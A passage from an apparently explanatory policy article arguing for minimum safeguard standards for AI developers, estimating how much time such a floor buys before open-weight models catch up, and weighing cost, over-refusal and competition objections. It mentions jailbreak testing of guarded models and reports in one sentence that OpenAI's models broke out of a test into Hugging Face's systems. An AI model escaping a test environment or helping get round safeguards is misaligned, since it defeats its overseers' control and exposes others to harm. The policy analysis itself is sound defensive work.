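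METR's template is stricter. A developer that followed it wouldn't publish the parameters of any model that could significantly help amateurs make a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. This would work only if every developer of such models followed the rule, because a single release would make that help permanently available.

### How much time a floor could buy

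A minimum standard that covers only closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, could still delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

The floor usually buys less time than this lag. Suppose a well-guarded model learns to do something dangerous in January, a weakly guarded closed model can do it in March, and an open-weight model can do it in July. Without a floor, attackers get the help in March. With a floor they have to wait until July, so they lose four months, although the open-weight model is six months behind the leader. In general,

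time gained = lag of the open-weight model − lag of the weakly guarded closed model

| Weakly guarded closed model's lag | Open-weight model's lag | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 3 months | None |

A minimum standard delays attackers by the full time that open-weight models lag behind the best closed model only if a weakly guarded company makes that model. If open-weight models overtake the weakly guarded closed models, the standard does not delay attackers who can use them. It would still hinder people who lack the skill or patience to set up anything other than an ordinary chatbot.

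The calculation assumes that the minimum standard is high enough to stop the attacker. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute have broken well-guarded models within hours, and attackers with similar skills wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight model. The standard would mainly delay attackers with less skill or time.

An average lag can also hide large differences between tasks. An open-weight model may write fraudulent emails as well as the best closed model but be much worse at finding flaws in well-tested software. A minimum standard would then do almost nothing against fraud but quite a lot against hacking. Stopping developers from training on closed models' answers would lengthen the lag if such training helps open-weight models catch up. Anthropic has accused Zhipu and Alibaba of training their models on Claude's answers.

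The value of a few months depends on how defenders use them. Software companies could use the leading model to find and repair many of the flaws that attackers would later look for. Preparing for a biological attack takes much longer, since it involves developing new vaccines and building factories to produce them. But the delay would apply to every new capability, so if the gap stayed at four months, defenders would have four months to prepare for each one before less skilled attackers could use it.

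### Objections to a floor

Safeguards cost money, and a rule would force some companies to spend more than they want to. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after its own models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the figure isn't a direct estimate of the cost of jailbreak filters. Jailbreak filters have become much cheaper, and smaller companies can download safeguard models for free.

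Testing is cheap as well, at least with fixed attacks. FAR.AI's random search on Gemini cost about $5,000. Paying staff to find new weaknesses and repair the filters month after month probably costs more. A shared service could spread that cost across several companies.

A stronger objection is that a floor would lead companies to refuse too many harmless requests. FAR.AI's standard doesn't count these refusals. Suppose one company stops 99% of attacks but refuses 10% of harmless biology questions, while another stops 97% and refuses 0.5%. A floor of 98% would pass the first company and fail the second, even though the second may well serve the public better.

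The remedy is to also limit wrongful refusals, using the figures GovAI wants companies to report. Vetted scientists would also need trusted access. Otherwise, researchers wrongly refused by every closed provider might turn to an open-weight model, where nobody watches for misuse.

Critics also fear that large companies would use minimum standards to keep out competitors. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies setting them. 李 reports worries that the planned body could make it harder for open-source developers to compete. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also expects stricter controls to make leading models harder to build.

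This concern is reasonable, because the companies that write a standard will naturally choose one they already meet. To guard against this, independent experts and smaller companies could have a say in the rules, and the standard could measure how well a model resists attack without requiring any particular technology. A small company could then pass with a free classifier if it worked well enough.

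Lawmakers could exempt small companies altogether, as New York does for developers with $500 million or less in annual revenue. But if a young company with few customers released a very capable model, the exemption would leave attackers the kind of weakly guarded provider that the minimum standards were meant to eliminate. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would cover such a company, though it would burden some small companies.
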